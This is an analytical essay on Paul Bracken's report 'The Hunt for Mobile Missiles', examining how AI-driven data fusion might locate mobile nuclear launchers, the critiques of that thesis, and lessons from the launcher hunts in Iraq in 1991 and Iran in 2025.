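# Paul Bracken's "The Hunt for Mobile Missiles": AI and the survival of nuclear forces

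## What the report is, and the nuclear ideas behind it

*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* is a book-length report on nuclear weapons and surveillance by Paul Bracken, a professor of management and political science at Yale University. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Philadelphia, published it in September 2020 with the subtitle *Nuclear Weapons, AI, and the New Arms Race*. Bracken prepared it for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a grant-making foundation. The report is about mobile missiles, which are land-based missiles carried on a truck or similar vehicle. This vehicle, called the launcher, usually also raises and fires the missile. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states field mobile missiles because they believe an enemy must find a missile before it can hit it.

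Bracken thinks that belief is going out of date. Major powers are getting better at tracking launchers by using AI to combine many ordinary sources of data, from satellite pictures to missile crews' phones, without needing a breakthrough sensor. States that lose confidence in their missiles will probably build more of them, and crises between nuclear powers will become more dangerous.

Bracken had already made the report's argument in spring 2016, in "The Cyber Threat to Nuclear Stability" in the journal *Orbis*. There he described the hunt for mobile missiles as "faster, cheaper, and better", a phrase he repeats throughout the 2020 report. What changed in between was mostly the label on the technology. In his own summary of the article, *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, on the Foreign Policy Research Institute's site, he names big data analytics as the linchpin and never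 mentions artificial intelligence. By May 2020, when he presented the work at the US National Defense University in a seminar titled *Mobile Missile Vulnerability* (2020), AI headed the list of technologies. His thesis is about putting scattered information together, and although AI is the latest and strongest tool for doing so, the thesis does not depend on any particular advance in AI.

### Surviving a first strike

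A nuclear force deters an attack only if the attacker expects retaliation. Deterrence therefore depends less on how many weapons a country owns than on how many would still work after an enemy struck first. Strategists call weapons that can survive and retaliate a second-strike force. An attack on an enemy's weapons and their command system is called counterforce. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press describe such strikes in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) as "aimed at disarming an adversary by destroying its nuclear weapons". Bracken worries especially about conventional counterforce, which uses precise non-nuclear weapons. It would kill fewer bystanders than a nuclear strike, so a leader might find it easier to order.

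Confidence in a second strike also affects how many weapons a state builds. Britain and France never tried to match Moscow's arsenal. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) points out that they sized their forces to get through Moscow's missile defenses. The United States and Russia have much larger arsenals, but they too have protected their second strike for decades by hiding weapons, for example on submarines, according to Rodriguez's *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* (2019).

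Analysts disagree about how much of a nuclear arsenal must survive an attack for it to deter one. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from NIDS, Japan's defense research institute, describes optimists who think even a vulnerable arsenal deters well, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening enough. If they are right, a better search for launchers matters less than Bracken supposes, at least as long as the attacker still has some doubt about escaping retaliation.

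Crisis stability means that neither side in a confrontation would gain by striking first. It breaks down when each side's fear of attack increases the other's. Suppose country A could destroy most of country B's missiles in their bases. B then has a reason to fire them before they are destroyed. A knows this, so it has a reason to strike even earlier, and B can work that out too. Thomas Schelling, the economist and strategist, called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". It can lead to war even if neither side wants one, as long as each believes that the other's weapons, or its own, would not survive a first strike.

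### Why the missiles went onto trucks

Bracken says the general move to mobile missiles began with the 1991 Gulf War. American laser-guided bombs and cruise missiles quickly destroyed nearly all of Iraq's fixed targets, but Iraq still fired 42 Scud missiles at Israel, by his count, using 1950s technology and trucks that American and Israeli forces failed to find in time. Other governments could see that the mobile missiles had survived far better than the fixed targets. GPS satellite navigation then made precise attacks even easier, because planners no longer had to prepare contour maps for each cruise missile's route. India, Pakistan, Israel, Russia, China and North Korea all shifted effort to mobile missiles.

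Supply as well as demand helped missiles spread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian engineers sold their know-how abroad, and Russia, desperate for hard currency, sold launch vehicles. China bought launchers built for the Soviet SS-20 and used them for its missile buildup facing Taiwan. Missiles also suited states that could not run a good air force. They need no pilots and little maintenance, each additional one costs less than the one before, and the order to fire passes through fewer layers of command. Bracken gives the example of Egypt under President Gamal Abdel Nasser. Israel destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground within hours in 1967, and by Bracken's account Nasser did not learn of it for two days.

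Bracken's chronology is a little too neat. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a truck-mounted nuclear missile, in the 1970s, so the practice already existed when it spread after 1991. Bracken also overstates his case when he calls mobile missiles the preferred nuclear weapon of nearly every country except the United States, since Britain, as he mentions elsewhere, relies entirely on submarines. He is right that the United States is an exception, though. Washington considered putting its MX missile on rail cars, trucks and even barges in the Great Lakes, then settled on shuffling missiles around Utah to hide their locations. Cost and local opposition killed the plan.

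### Accuracy, search and the max-min model

To analyze the contest between missiles and the people looking for them, Bracken goes back to an operations research model of the 1960s, which he takes from John Danskin's *The Theory of Max-Min and Its Application to Weapons Allocation Problems* (1967). The moves in this model are investments, spread over years. One state, the hider, builds a nuclear force. Its rival, the seeker, looks at that force and spends its own money on whatever would damage it most. The hider knows this is coming, so it picks the force that leaves it best off after the seeker has done its worst. Bracken explains this in words. In symbols, let *x* be the force the hider buys, *y* the seeker's response, and *S(x, y)* the number of weapons that survive a first strike. The hider's problem is then:

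max over *x* of [ min over *y* of *S(x, y)* ]

This is why the problem is called "max-min". The important choice is *S*. Two arsenals of equal size can have very different values of *S*, so Bracken criticizes institutes that only count warheads.

The seeker can put money into accuracy or into search. Accuracy is how close to the target a weapon lands. It is usually measured by circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads should fall. Bracken's rule is that killing power rises with the square of accuracy, so doubling accuracy, which means halving the CEP, quadruples killing power. This is because halving a circle's radius cuts its area to a quarter. The chance of a kill rises less than fourfold. If misses scatter in the usual bell-curve fashion, a warhead whose lethal radius equals its CEP has a 50 percent chance of destroying the target.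 Halving the CEP raises that chance to about 94 percent, and further accuracy adds almost nothing. Bracken puts the CEP of laser-guided or GPS-guided weapons at 1 to 5 meters, close enough for a conventional warhead to destroy a launcher if the seeker knows where it is.

That proviso is about search, which Bracken measures by the time it takes to find a target: minutes, hours, days or, for some targets, forever. Analysts often use reconnaissance spending as a stand-in for this measure. He argues that during the Cold War, doubling the budget for spy planes, satellites and submarine hunting would have cut the time to find a given target only slightly.

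The table below groups nuclear weapons by how much accuracy and searching an attacker would need to destroy them. The first three rows are Bracken's Cold War table, and the last two follow from his descriptions of parked bombers and mobile missiles.

| Weapon | To find | To kill once found |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles in silos | Easy | Hard |
| Missiles on submarines at sea | Hard | Easy |
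| Bombers dispersed or in the air | Hard | Easy |
| Bombers parked at known airfields | Easy | Easy |
| Mobile missiles in the field | Hard | Easy |

Satellites could locate silos from the early 1960s, but reinforced concrete protected the missiles unless a warhead exploded very close, and the silos were far enough apart that one warhead could destroy at most one. A submarine would not survive a depth charge or torpedo, but the Soviet navy could not search enough ocean to find many. None of these protections is permanent. By the 1980s, better guidance and missiles that each carried 8 to 12 warheads had made silos look vulnerable, at least in theory. Meanwhile, the United States was penetrating Soviet naval communications and developing sensors that made Soviet submarines easier to find.

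Mobile missiles depend on concealment more than silos do because they have little physical protection. The container around the missile keeps out rain and dust, but a rifle bullet can go through it. Bracken cites a 1958 RAND study of how missile transporters would respond to nuclear blast, and he reports from Cold War work of this kind that even very heavy trucks tip over at 4 to 5 pounds per square inch of overpressure, which a nuclear weapon can produce over a wide area. If the enemy learns a silo's position, the silo still has its concrete, but a mobile launcher that has been found is vulnerable in the same way as a parked bomber.

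Invented numbers can illustrate how this affects the hider's choice. Suppose the hider can afford either 20 missiles in silos or 10 on trucks, and the seeker can then afford either an accuracy program or a search program. Each cell gives the number of missiles that survive a first strike.

| Hider's force | Seeker buys accuracy | Seeker buys search, Cold War quality | Seeker buys search, much improved |
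|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in silos | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 10 on trucks | 9 | 8 | 2 |

With Cold War search, the worst case for silos is 4 survivors and the worst case for trucks is 8, so the hider buys trucks. Many governments made roughly this decision after 1991. With much improved search, the worst case for trucks drops to 2, and the hider has bought the wrong force. If it keeps to trucks and wants 8 survivors again, it needs 40 launchers, because the seeker now destroys four in five. The hider therefore quadruples its force even though the seeker has added no nuclear weapons, which is the mechanism behind Bracken's prediction of an arms race.

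The order of moves matters too. If the seeker with improved search had to commit first, it would choose accuracy, the hider would respond by choosing trucks, and 9 missiles would survive. When the seeker moves second, only 4 survive. Bracken expresses this as max-min not equaling min-max, and he concludes that his framework is not game theory. That conclusion is too strong, because game theorists routinely study sequential moves. The framework does leave out bluffing and brinkmanship, so it is useful for thinking about decades of spending but poorly suited to analyzing a short crisis.

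A more serious limitation is that Bracken never puts numbers in the cells. His case amounts to saying that the return on search spending used to be very poor and is now good. He gives reasons to believe this empirical claim but doesn't estimate the curve relating spending to results.

### Was reconnaissance missing from the theory?

Bracken offers the model to fix a gap in academic deterrence theory, which, he writes, "has no variable in any of its models to represent reconnaissance". This complaint is plausible for the standard stability calculation, which starts from a known number of weapons at known places and estimates how many survive an exchange, but it is wrong as a description of what scholars had written by 2020.

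Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green had addressed the question directly five years earlier. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), they argued that the United States built substantial intelligence capabilities for tracking submarines and mobile missiles, both during and after the Cold War, and that these efforts had important successes which most analysts underrate. By 2006, Lieber and Press had claimed that the United States had, or would soon have, the ability to destroy every Russian strategic launcher in a first strike, a claim discussed in the commentary *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006). Their 2017 article, *The New Era of Counterforce*, is closer still to Bracken. It argues that states have protected their arsenals by hardening and concealment, and that leaps in weapons accuracy and remote sensing, which Bracken calls accuracy and search, have undercut both. Bracken's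 footnotes don't cite the 2015 or 2017 article, though they do cite a 2000 RAND study on attacking elusive ground targets.

By the time Bracken's report came out, this literature already had critics. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2018) debated it in *New Era or New Error?*, in the journal *International Security*. A letter to the editor published the same year by the American Physical Society (APS) objected that Lieber and Press had not compared hiders with seekers. The letter accepted that sensors are improving, but noted that electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons are too, so nobody can say who gains the advantage without a comparison. Max-min is a framework for making that comparison, because it makes each side respond to the other. It would have been a good answer to the letter if Bracken had filled in the details.

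Bracken sharply contrasts the Cold War, when hardly anyone could find a moving target, with the present, when digital technology makes it possible. If American intelligence was already tracking some mobile missiles in the 1980s, as Long and Green's history indicates, the difference between the two periods is smaller than he claims. That would support his conclusion that such forces are vulnerable, but weaken the suggestion that AI made them so.

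Bracken's *Orbis* article came out a year before *The New Era of Counterforce* and had a different starting point, the daily work of running a mobile force. He credits this subject to the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who gave a section of *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) to the "Problems of Mobile Systems". A missile in a silo needs only the order to fire, but the crew of a missile on a truck must also be told where and when to move. The missile needs fuel, spare parts and guards, and new aiming data each time it stops, and much of this has to be arranged by radio. Bracken's contribution was to treat all that traffic as evidence, and to borrow from marketing the idea of a "touchpoint", any contact through which an observer can learn about a missile, its crew or its support. He also gave far more attention than the scholars of counterforce to what a government signals, and risks, when it orders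 its launchers out of their bases.

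## How AI could combine scattered traces to locate a missile

Bracken argues that launchers are getting easier to find. Running missiles from trucks has always been awkward in ways that leave evidence, he says, and phones, cameras, drones and computer networks now record much of that evidence, which AI can put together.

### The old weaknesses

The largest mobile missiles are so cumbersome in the field that Bracken prefers to call them "portable" or "relocatable". Parade footage is misleading because it shows a launcher driving along a thick, level road with no warhead on board and no support trucks behind it. In the field, many roads can't bear the launcher's weight, some overpasses are too low, and it can get stuck in mud if it leaves the road. Before firing, it has to stop, steady itself with spades that dig into the ground, and raise the missile. A searcher looking for a large launcher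 therefore has much less ground to cover than the total area of North Korea or Pakistan, because the launcher can't use most of it.

Much of a mobile force's radio traffic comes from things going wrong. A truck slides into a ditch, a hydraulic lift fails or an accident blocks the highway, and the crew has to ask headquarters what to do. American missile crews in Cold War Europe could not choose their own routes, so if a road was blocked they had to wait for new orders. Bracken expects headquarters to control routes today too, because junior officers are unlikely to know what enemy satellites and drones can see.

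Nearly all states with mobile missiles also keep the warheads apart from the missiles in peacetime, so that a rogue crew or thieves cannot get a complete weapon. The warheads have their own guards, vehicles and chain of command. Before a launch, the organizations that handle the warheads and the missiles have to coordinate and meet, which means more messages and convoys.

Practice would reduce the mishaps, but it is expensive because moving parts wear out and a mobile force needs more guards and repair technicians than one in silos. Bracken expects governments to save money by cutting exercises, even though crews learn most from the first few. Government leaders may not realize how badly the force performs. A 1977 Hudson Institute study of nuclear weapons security, which Bracken co-wrote, found that the more serious an accident was, the less likely officers were to report it to headquarters.

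Most of this evidence comes from American experience. Bracken extends it to North Korea and Pakistan, whose crews he thinks are less well trained, but he doesn't describe an exercise by either country. The weaknesses should matter less for Russia and China, which can afford better vehicles and more practice. Bracken says these weaknesses led the Pentagon to drop a mobile medium-range missile in the 1960s, but he adds in a footnote that it still fielded two kinds of mobile missile in Europe in the 1980s.

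### What leaves a trace

Bracken borrows the marketing idea of touchpoints, the contacts between a customer and a company, and treats the missile as the customer and a foreign intelligence service as the company. His figure shows twenty touchpoints, only four of which existed in the Cold War.

| Kind of data | What it might reveal | Cold War equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and radar from satellites, aircraft and drones | Vehicles of a telltale size and shape | Satellite and spy-plane photographs |
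| Communications | Unusual traffic between units and headquarters | Radio intercepts that people listened to on headphones |
| Movements of people, from phones and street cameras | Crews or officers gathering at odd times | Spies and tailing |
| Computer records | Maintenance, fuel and plans | Captured papers and codebooks |
| Social media | Call-ups, road closures and sightings | Local newspapers |

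Most of these sources don't have to show the missile itself. A fuel truck or a communications van may be easier to spot. Even the lubrication schedule for a launcher's engine could help, since long gaps between oil changes would suggest that the crew rarely takes the launcher out.

Bracken's count of touchpoints is loose. The figure shows twenty, but elsewhere he says that he quickly found at least 25. Some of the twenty are also ways of processing data. Facial recognition and license plate readers, for example, are not really separate sources, because both use pictures from cameras and would stop working if the cameras failed.

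Bracken's argument about scale is stronger. He guesses that 20,000 people might be involved in a North Korean or Pakistani missile program, including crews, guards and support staff. Hackers stole 20 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management in 2015, and he calls even that number small. Storing and searching data on 20,000 people is easy, but the intelligence service still has to learn who they are, which may be much harder in a closed country.

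The other big change is that information is processed faster. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American aerial photographs were 24 to 48 hours out of date. Bracken estimates that information took about a hundred times longer to process during the Cold War than it does now. A hundredfold speedup would cut a 48-hour delay to about half an hour. A truck averaging 30 kilometers an hour could travel 1,440 kilometers in 48 hours, but only about 15 in half an hour. The area it could have reached grows with the square of the distance, so a delay a hundred times shorter makes that area ten thousand times smaller. If the truck has to stay on a few strong roads, the searcher has even less ground to check.

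### From collection to operations

Businesses use the term "value chain" for the linked activities that deliver a product or service. Bracken's value chain for hunting missiles has five main links. Collection gathers reports from the touchpoints. Fusion combines them into one estimate of where a target is and what it is doing. Assessment means judging the significance of that estimate, for instance whether the other side is holding a drill or preparing for war. Distribution gets the result to commanders and weapons. Operations covers whatever commanders do next, which could be an attack, a public warning or a higher state of readiness. Bracken prefers this term to the military's "kill chain" because a kill chain leaves out political signals.

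AI is used mainly to collect and fuse data. It can pick vehicles out of video, match a phone's track to a drone picture, and direct other sensors to look more closely. In his earlier article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Bracken compared this to Uber sending cars to parts of a city that it knows will be busy. When a report makes it more likely that a launcher is in one area, more of the search moves there, and the new reports then update the estimate. His diagram of this process has only nine touchpoints because he doesn't think all twenty need to work.

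Information can also fail to reach the forces that must act on it. When North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in 1968, the US Navy had kept the ship's location so secret that no suitable forces stood ready to defend it. The alert aircraft nearby had racks for nuclear bombs, and finding others took 24 hours, which was too late.

Bracken's best evidence that the whole chain matters comes from cruise missiles. By the early 2000s, American engineers had little left to gain by making them more accurate. But in Afghanistan it still took 24 to 48 hours to hit a target after finding it, partly because officials in Washington had to review the risk to civilians. Streamlined reviews and automatic checks against databases of sensitive sites cut this to an hour or less, which made the same missile much more useful against mobile targets.

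Bracken nevertheless wants political leaders inside the chain. He worries that routine procedures, groupthink or AI could mishandle a nuclear crisis, and that civilians may approve systems they don't understand. His model is President Eisenhower, who put the CIA in charge of U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union and insisted on approving each one. Eisenhower wanted a civilian to weigh the danger of losing a plane and to make sure no flight took place at a politically sensitive time. This safeguard failed in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 just before he was due to meet their leaders.

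Bracken doesn't resolve the tension between speed and presidential control. The cruise missile became more useful because officials spent less time on reviews, but requiring a president to approve each step adds time back. A careful decision may come after the launcher has moved. Leaders could approve some actions in advance, but then they would be deciding before they knew the circumstances.

### When a second sensor helps

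Bracken says that combining sources gives a better estimate of a missile's location, but he doesn't show how much better. To take an invented example, suppose a country has 50 launchers on its roads among 100,000 other vehicles, and a sensor detects 99 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles. The sensor finds about 50 launchers but also produces 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 5 percent of its alarms are real.

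If analysts add a second, equally good sensor whose errors are independent of the first's, and count only the vehicles that both flag, they keep nearly all the launchers but only 10 of the 1,000 false alarms. About 83 percent of the remaining alarms are real.

| Search method | Launchers flagged | Other objects flagged | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | About 50 | 1,000 | Under 5% |
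| Two sensors with independent errors | 49 | 10 | 83% |
| The same two sensors, plus 50 decoys that fool both | 49 | 60 | 45% |
| Two sensors that make the same false alarms | 49 | 1,000 | Under 5% |

The last two rows show that the gain can disappear if one kind of decoy looks like a launcher to both sensors, because the second sensor then does not filter out the first sensor's false detections. Fifty such decoys reduce the share of real launchers to 45 percent, and about a thousand would bring it back below 5 percent.

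The same arithmetic works for weaker clues. Start with the odds that a random vehicle is a launcher, which are 50 to 100,000, or 1 to 2,000. Each independent clue multiplies the odds by its hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate:

odds after *n* clues = (1 / 2,000) × (hit rate / false-alarm rate)^*n*

For the sensors above, the ratio is 0.99 / 0.01, or 99. Suppose instead that each clue is only three times as likely to appear with a launcher as with another vehicle. One such clue raises the chance that a vehicle is a launcher from 0.05 percent to only 0.15 percent. Ten independent clues multiply the odds by 59,049 and raise the chance to about 97 percent. This is the strongest argument for Bracken's view that the hunt doesn't need a breakthrough sensor. But if all ten clues come from the same phone network, and one misunderstanding about a convoy explains them all, they are worth about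 as much as one clue.

Requiring sensors to agree also means missing more launchers. If clouds, tunnels or silent radios mean that each sensor detects only 70 percent of launchers, two independent sensors will both detect only 49 percent. A searcher who wants few false alarms may therefore have to miss half the force. Better fusion software can weigh partial evidence instead of requiring agreement, but it can't find a launcher that left no trace.

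### Customers who want to hide

Many of Bracken's examples come from business. Uber combines phones, maps and payments to move cars around a city. Shops use beacons, small radio transmitters that detect a customer's phone and prompt a discount offer. Bracken says a Disney resort uses AI-directed cameras to estimate how much guests are enjoying themselves from their faces, posture and gait. These cases show that organizations can track large numbers of moving people and vehicles cheaply.

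But a missile crew has reason to hide, whereas an Uber driver wants Uber to know where the car is and a Disney guest has no particular reason to hide. Mistakes are also less serious for businesses. A shop that sends a coupon to the wrong person loses almost nothing and soon learns whether the offer worked. An intelligence service that mistakes a timber truck for a launcher may never find out, so it has less chance to correct its system.

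Bracken mentions one business case that involves hiding. Uber showed "phantom" cars to regulators posing as customers, and the cars vanished when the regulators tried to hail them. Uber controlled the data and used it to fool the regulators who were watching it. A government with mobile missiles would have good reason to try something similar.

Bracken acknowledges that his management frameworks "do not predict what is going to happen". They help to work out what a tracking system would need and where it might fail, but they can't be used to estimate how many launchers it would find. His forecast of rapid progress relies on the speed of commercial innovation. He also concedes that a state can't build such a system just by buying more drones and satellite pictures. It might find the occasional missile by luck, but to do better it would need years of observation to learn how phone signals and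 traffic patterns correspond to real movements.

That requirement is hard to reconcile with his first premise. Crews that rarely practice make more mistakes in a crisis, but they also give an observer less to learn from beforehand. Bracken says that no country has ever dispersed its whole mobile missile force. An AI system would therefore have to recognize a full dispersal without having seen one. It could learn from small exercises and the appearance of the vehicles, but nobody could be sure that the patterns would hold in a real emergency.

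### What is public about real programs

The closest public match to Bracken's idea is secret US military research that Reuters disclosed two years before his report. *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* (2018) reported that the military was spending more on research into using AI to anticipate missile launches and to track and target mobile launchers. The software would search satellite images and other data for signs of launch preparation. Officials hoped that early warning would leave time for diplomacy, or for destroying the missile before launch. War Defence News' summary of the story, *The Pentagon Wants An AI Program To Spot, Track, And Target* (2018), said that a pilot project was looking at North Korea and might expand to Iran, Russia and China. The Reuters reporter, Phil Stewart, told Texas Standard that the work had gone from a concept to "an early prototype". He expected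 it to need years of further advances before people trusted it enough to use it in a war room.

Bracken points to Project Maven, which he describes, based on press reports, as an effort to put machine vision on drones so that they could pick out objects of a certain size and shape. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 because drones were producing video faster than analysts could watch it, according to *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Maven's software found and labeled objects automatically, which is useful in a hunt for launchers, but fusing twenty sources is a much bigger task.

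Researchers outside government had also shown how much time AI could save. Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, trained neural networks on fewer than 100 examples of Chinese sites, and one network reached an average accuracy of 98.2 percent. The method cut the time to search nearly 90,000 square kilometers from 60 hours to about 42 minutes, according to Fox News' *Researchers using facial recognition tech to find Chinese missile sites*. But these were air-defense sites, which stay in place during a search. Faster analysis helps find a moving launcher only if the image is also recent.

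In 2025, nearly five years after Bracken's report, the United States was still planning an important part of the collection system, at least publicly. Albon and Losey (2025) reported in *Defense officials advocate for diverse target-tracking architecture* that in May, defense officials wanted both aircraft and satellites for tracking moving targets until the Pentagon had defined its overall architecture. Albon (2025) reported in *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission* that in August, the Space Force planned to launch its first satellites for tracking moving targets on the ground within a year.

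Work has also continued on the other end of the chain, where commanders choose targets. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, described software meant to speed up that choice, along with concerns about the power and governance of such agents. AI has improved so much since 2020 that software is probably no longer the main obstacle to Bracken's system. Fresh data and reliable training examples are harder to get.

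None of these public accounts describes a working system that combines many sources to track a country's launchers. Such a system could exist in secret, but outside analysts haven't treated the problem as solved. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* calls mobile launchers "extremely difficult to locate for long enough to successfully strike".

Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI could also help locate missiles in a way Bracken doesn't emphasize, by speeding up military research and making huge constellations of surveillance satellites affordable. This would take far more hardware than Bracken's approach, but it would work even if missile crews didn't carry phones.

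## Whether finding missiles is enough to disarm a country

Even an excellent tracking system might not let a country attack safely. In a conventional war, destroying 90 percent of the enemy's missile launchers would be a great success, but if the missiles are nuclear, the remaining 10 percent could destroy several of the attacker's cities.

In a hypothetical force of 50 launchers, if the attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is *p*^50.

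| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

The first column has to cover every step of the attack. If the attacker must find a launcher, track it, get a weapon there in time and destroy it, and each step works 99 percent of the time, all four steps succeed only 96 percent of the time. The chance of destroying all 50 launchers is then about 13 percent.

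These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. If a tracking system worked perfectly 95 percent of the time and failed completely the other 5 percent, each launcher would still have a 95 percent chance of being destroyed, but the chance that none survived would be 95 percent instead of 8. When the system failed, all 50 launchers would survive.

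An attacker would struggle to tell which kind of system it had, because it can't rehearse a disarming strike on the real targets. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made this point in a March 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. His co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

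Missile defense makes disarming a country easier, since the attacker may be able to stop missiles from the few launchers it misses. Pimpale credits the United States with 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of stopping a missile. If it fires four at each incoming missile, and their failures are independent, about 4 percent of missiles get through. It would then have an 88 percent chance of stopping all the missiles in an attack of three, and a 63 percent chance in an attack of eleven, which would use up its interceptors. Decoys would lower those odds. These interceptors also protect only the United States, so a surviving North Korean launcher could still threaten Seoul or Tokyo.

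### How far a launcher can move

Knowing where a launcher is at one moment isn't enough, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The attacker has to track all the launchers at once, perhaps across a very large country, and send their positions to its forces. The launchers can then move before its weapons arrive.

A launcher traveling at speed *v* for time *t* could be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². The table below assumes that launchers travel at 40 kilometers an hour and that one nuclear explosion disables any launcher within 3 kilometers. The warhead counts are minimums, because blast circles have to overlap to cover an area completely.

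| Delay | Area where the launcher could be | Warheads to cover it | Warheads for 50 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 140 square km | 5 | 250 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 square km | 45 | 2,250 |
| 1 hour | 5,000 square km | 178 | 8,900 |

Winter-Levy says most unclassified models of an attack on mobile launchers assume this kind of nuclear bombardment. AI could therefore help the attacker a great deal without locating the launchers exactly, since a smaller search area takes fewer warheads to cover.

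Roads help the attacker too. Suppose the launcher can leave along only three roads, with no junctions. After an hour it is somewhere on 120 kilometers of road, which 20 warheads could cover, instead of the 178 needed for the whole circle. The length of road grows in proportion to the delay, whereas the area of the circle grows with the square of the delay. Each junction reduces this advantage.

Conventional weapons can't make up for delay by bombarding an area. If each one destroys a launcher within 50 meters, covering 140 square kilometers would take nearly 18,000 of them. This is a serious problem for the conventional strikes Bracken has in mind. His answer is that the tracking system would keep updating the weapons' targeting computers, and that some unmanned weapons could search for launchers themselves when they arrived. But then the sensors would have to follow each launcher almost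 until impact.

The defender can exploit any break in that coverage. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* describes the hunt as a contest over uncertainty. The attacker estimates how likely a launcher is to be in each possible place and uses sensors to rule places out. The defender moves only when no sensor is watching, so the attacker's uncertainty grows with every gap. An average delay can therefore be misleading, because the launchers will drive mostly during the longest gaps.

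### Geist's objection and Bracken's answer

Bracken's report doesn't seem to have received a full published review. The most direct response is in Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that collecting more data won't make nuclear forces easy to destroy. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) reviews the book and sets out its argument.

Geist cites *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* as an example of the belief that AI will finally give commanders "splendid situational awareness". This is a little unfair to Bracken. The phrase is Geist's, and he quotes only "synergistic effect" from the page he cites, which is how Bracken describes what happens when sensors work together. Bracken predicts much better tracking, a weaker claim than an all-seeing system, but Geist's objections apply to that claim too.

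One objection is that the data may be wrong, because a sensor can malfunction or an enemy can plant false reports. Analysts need some theory of which reports to distrust, but they can't get it just by collecting more reports, because those may be unreliable too.

Geist's other objection comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Extra data can rule out wrong answers but also make the right answer harder to compute. For example, if two satellite pictures each show ten trucks, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks between them, but a good algorithm finds the best match quickly. With three or more pictures, no known algorithm always finds the best match quickly.

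The computing problem may not matter much in practice. Lin points out that the hardest cases may be rare and that an approximate answer may be good enough. Someone hunting 50 trucks doesn't need a perfect picture of the whole country. Unreliable data is harder to overcome, and it can make the computing problem worse, since a defender could create confusing cases by having convoys of real and fake launchers cross paths.

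Geist also thinks AI will help the hider more than the seeker. The hider knows its own forces, so it can simulate an attack on them and test many ways of defeating it. The attacker must plan without knowing which methods the hider has chosen. Lin compares this with earlier contests in which bombers jammed radar and missiles carried decoys to counter missile defenses.

Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson criticize the general thesis that AI threatens nuclear forces, rather than Bracken's version of it. In War on the Rocks, they argue that AI lacks good data on these forces and can't make up for the shortage.

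Bracken foresees much of this, including decoy missiles, doctored images and "virtual electronic missiles", which exist only as false signals. He stresses generative adversarial networks, an AI method in which one neural network makes fakes and another tries to detect them, so that the fakes improve. He thinks the most likely countermeasure is to build more missiles. But he gives no reason to expect the seeker to stay ahead. His max-min model assumes that the seeker moves last, while Geist in effect lets the hider respond again.

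Some countermeasures need very little technology. Lalwani, drawing on work by the researcher Thomas MacDonald, suggests covering roads with netting and building decoys. If a country adds 150 convincing decoys to its 50 launchers, an attacker who can't tell them apart needs four times as many weapons. Driving faster also helps, because doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area where it could be. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites. Older precautions, such as moving at night or under cloud, are less useful than they were because they hide a launcher from ordinary cameras but not from satellite radar.

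China has spent heavily on tunnels. In *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*, Liu reports former Chinese colonel Wang Xiangsui's claim that an "underground Great Wall" lets the military hide its missiles and move them around. Satellites can watch known entrances, but they can't follow a launcher inside.

### The launcher hunts in Iraq and Iran

The 1991 hunt for Iraq's Scuds shows that reported kills can be unreliable. Coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed roughly 20 more, although Iraq probably had fewer than 40. The US Air Force's Gulf War Air Power Survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. It concluded that most of the supposed launchers were decoys or other vehicles, such as tanker trucks. Even when aircrews did see a launcher, they usually couldn't aim at it in time. Only eight of the 42 such sightings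 counted in the survey led to an attack.

Israel did far better against Iran in June 2025. On the fourth day of the war, its military said it had destroyed more than 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's total. By then Israeli aircraft could operate over much of western Iran, and Israeli agents had smuggled in drones to attack launchers from inside the country. The campaign is some of the best evidence for Bracken's view that several ordinary methods can work well together. But Iran was still firing on the twelfth and last day, when one of its missiles killed four people in Beersheba.

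*Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers Israel's campaign together with Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian bombers and concludes that the standard for a survivable force is getting harder to meet. The Ukrainian attack is little evidence about finding hidden forces, though, because the bombers were parked at known airfields.

Neither launcher hunt comes close to a disarming strike on a nuclear power. Israel had days to wear down Iran's force, and each Iranian launch helped reveal a launcher's position. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state would have to destroy the launchers before they fired, without those clues. If it destroyed a third of 100 nuclear launchers in four days, the other 67 would have four days to retaliate. Russia and China also have much stronger air defenses than Iran had. North Korea is a closer match to Iran, but its mountains and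 tunnels would make the search harder.

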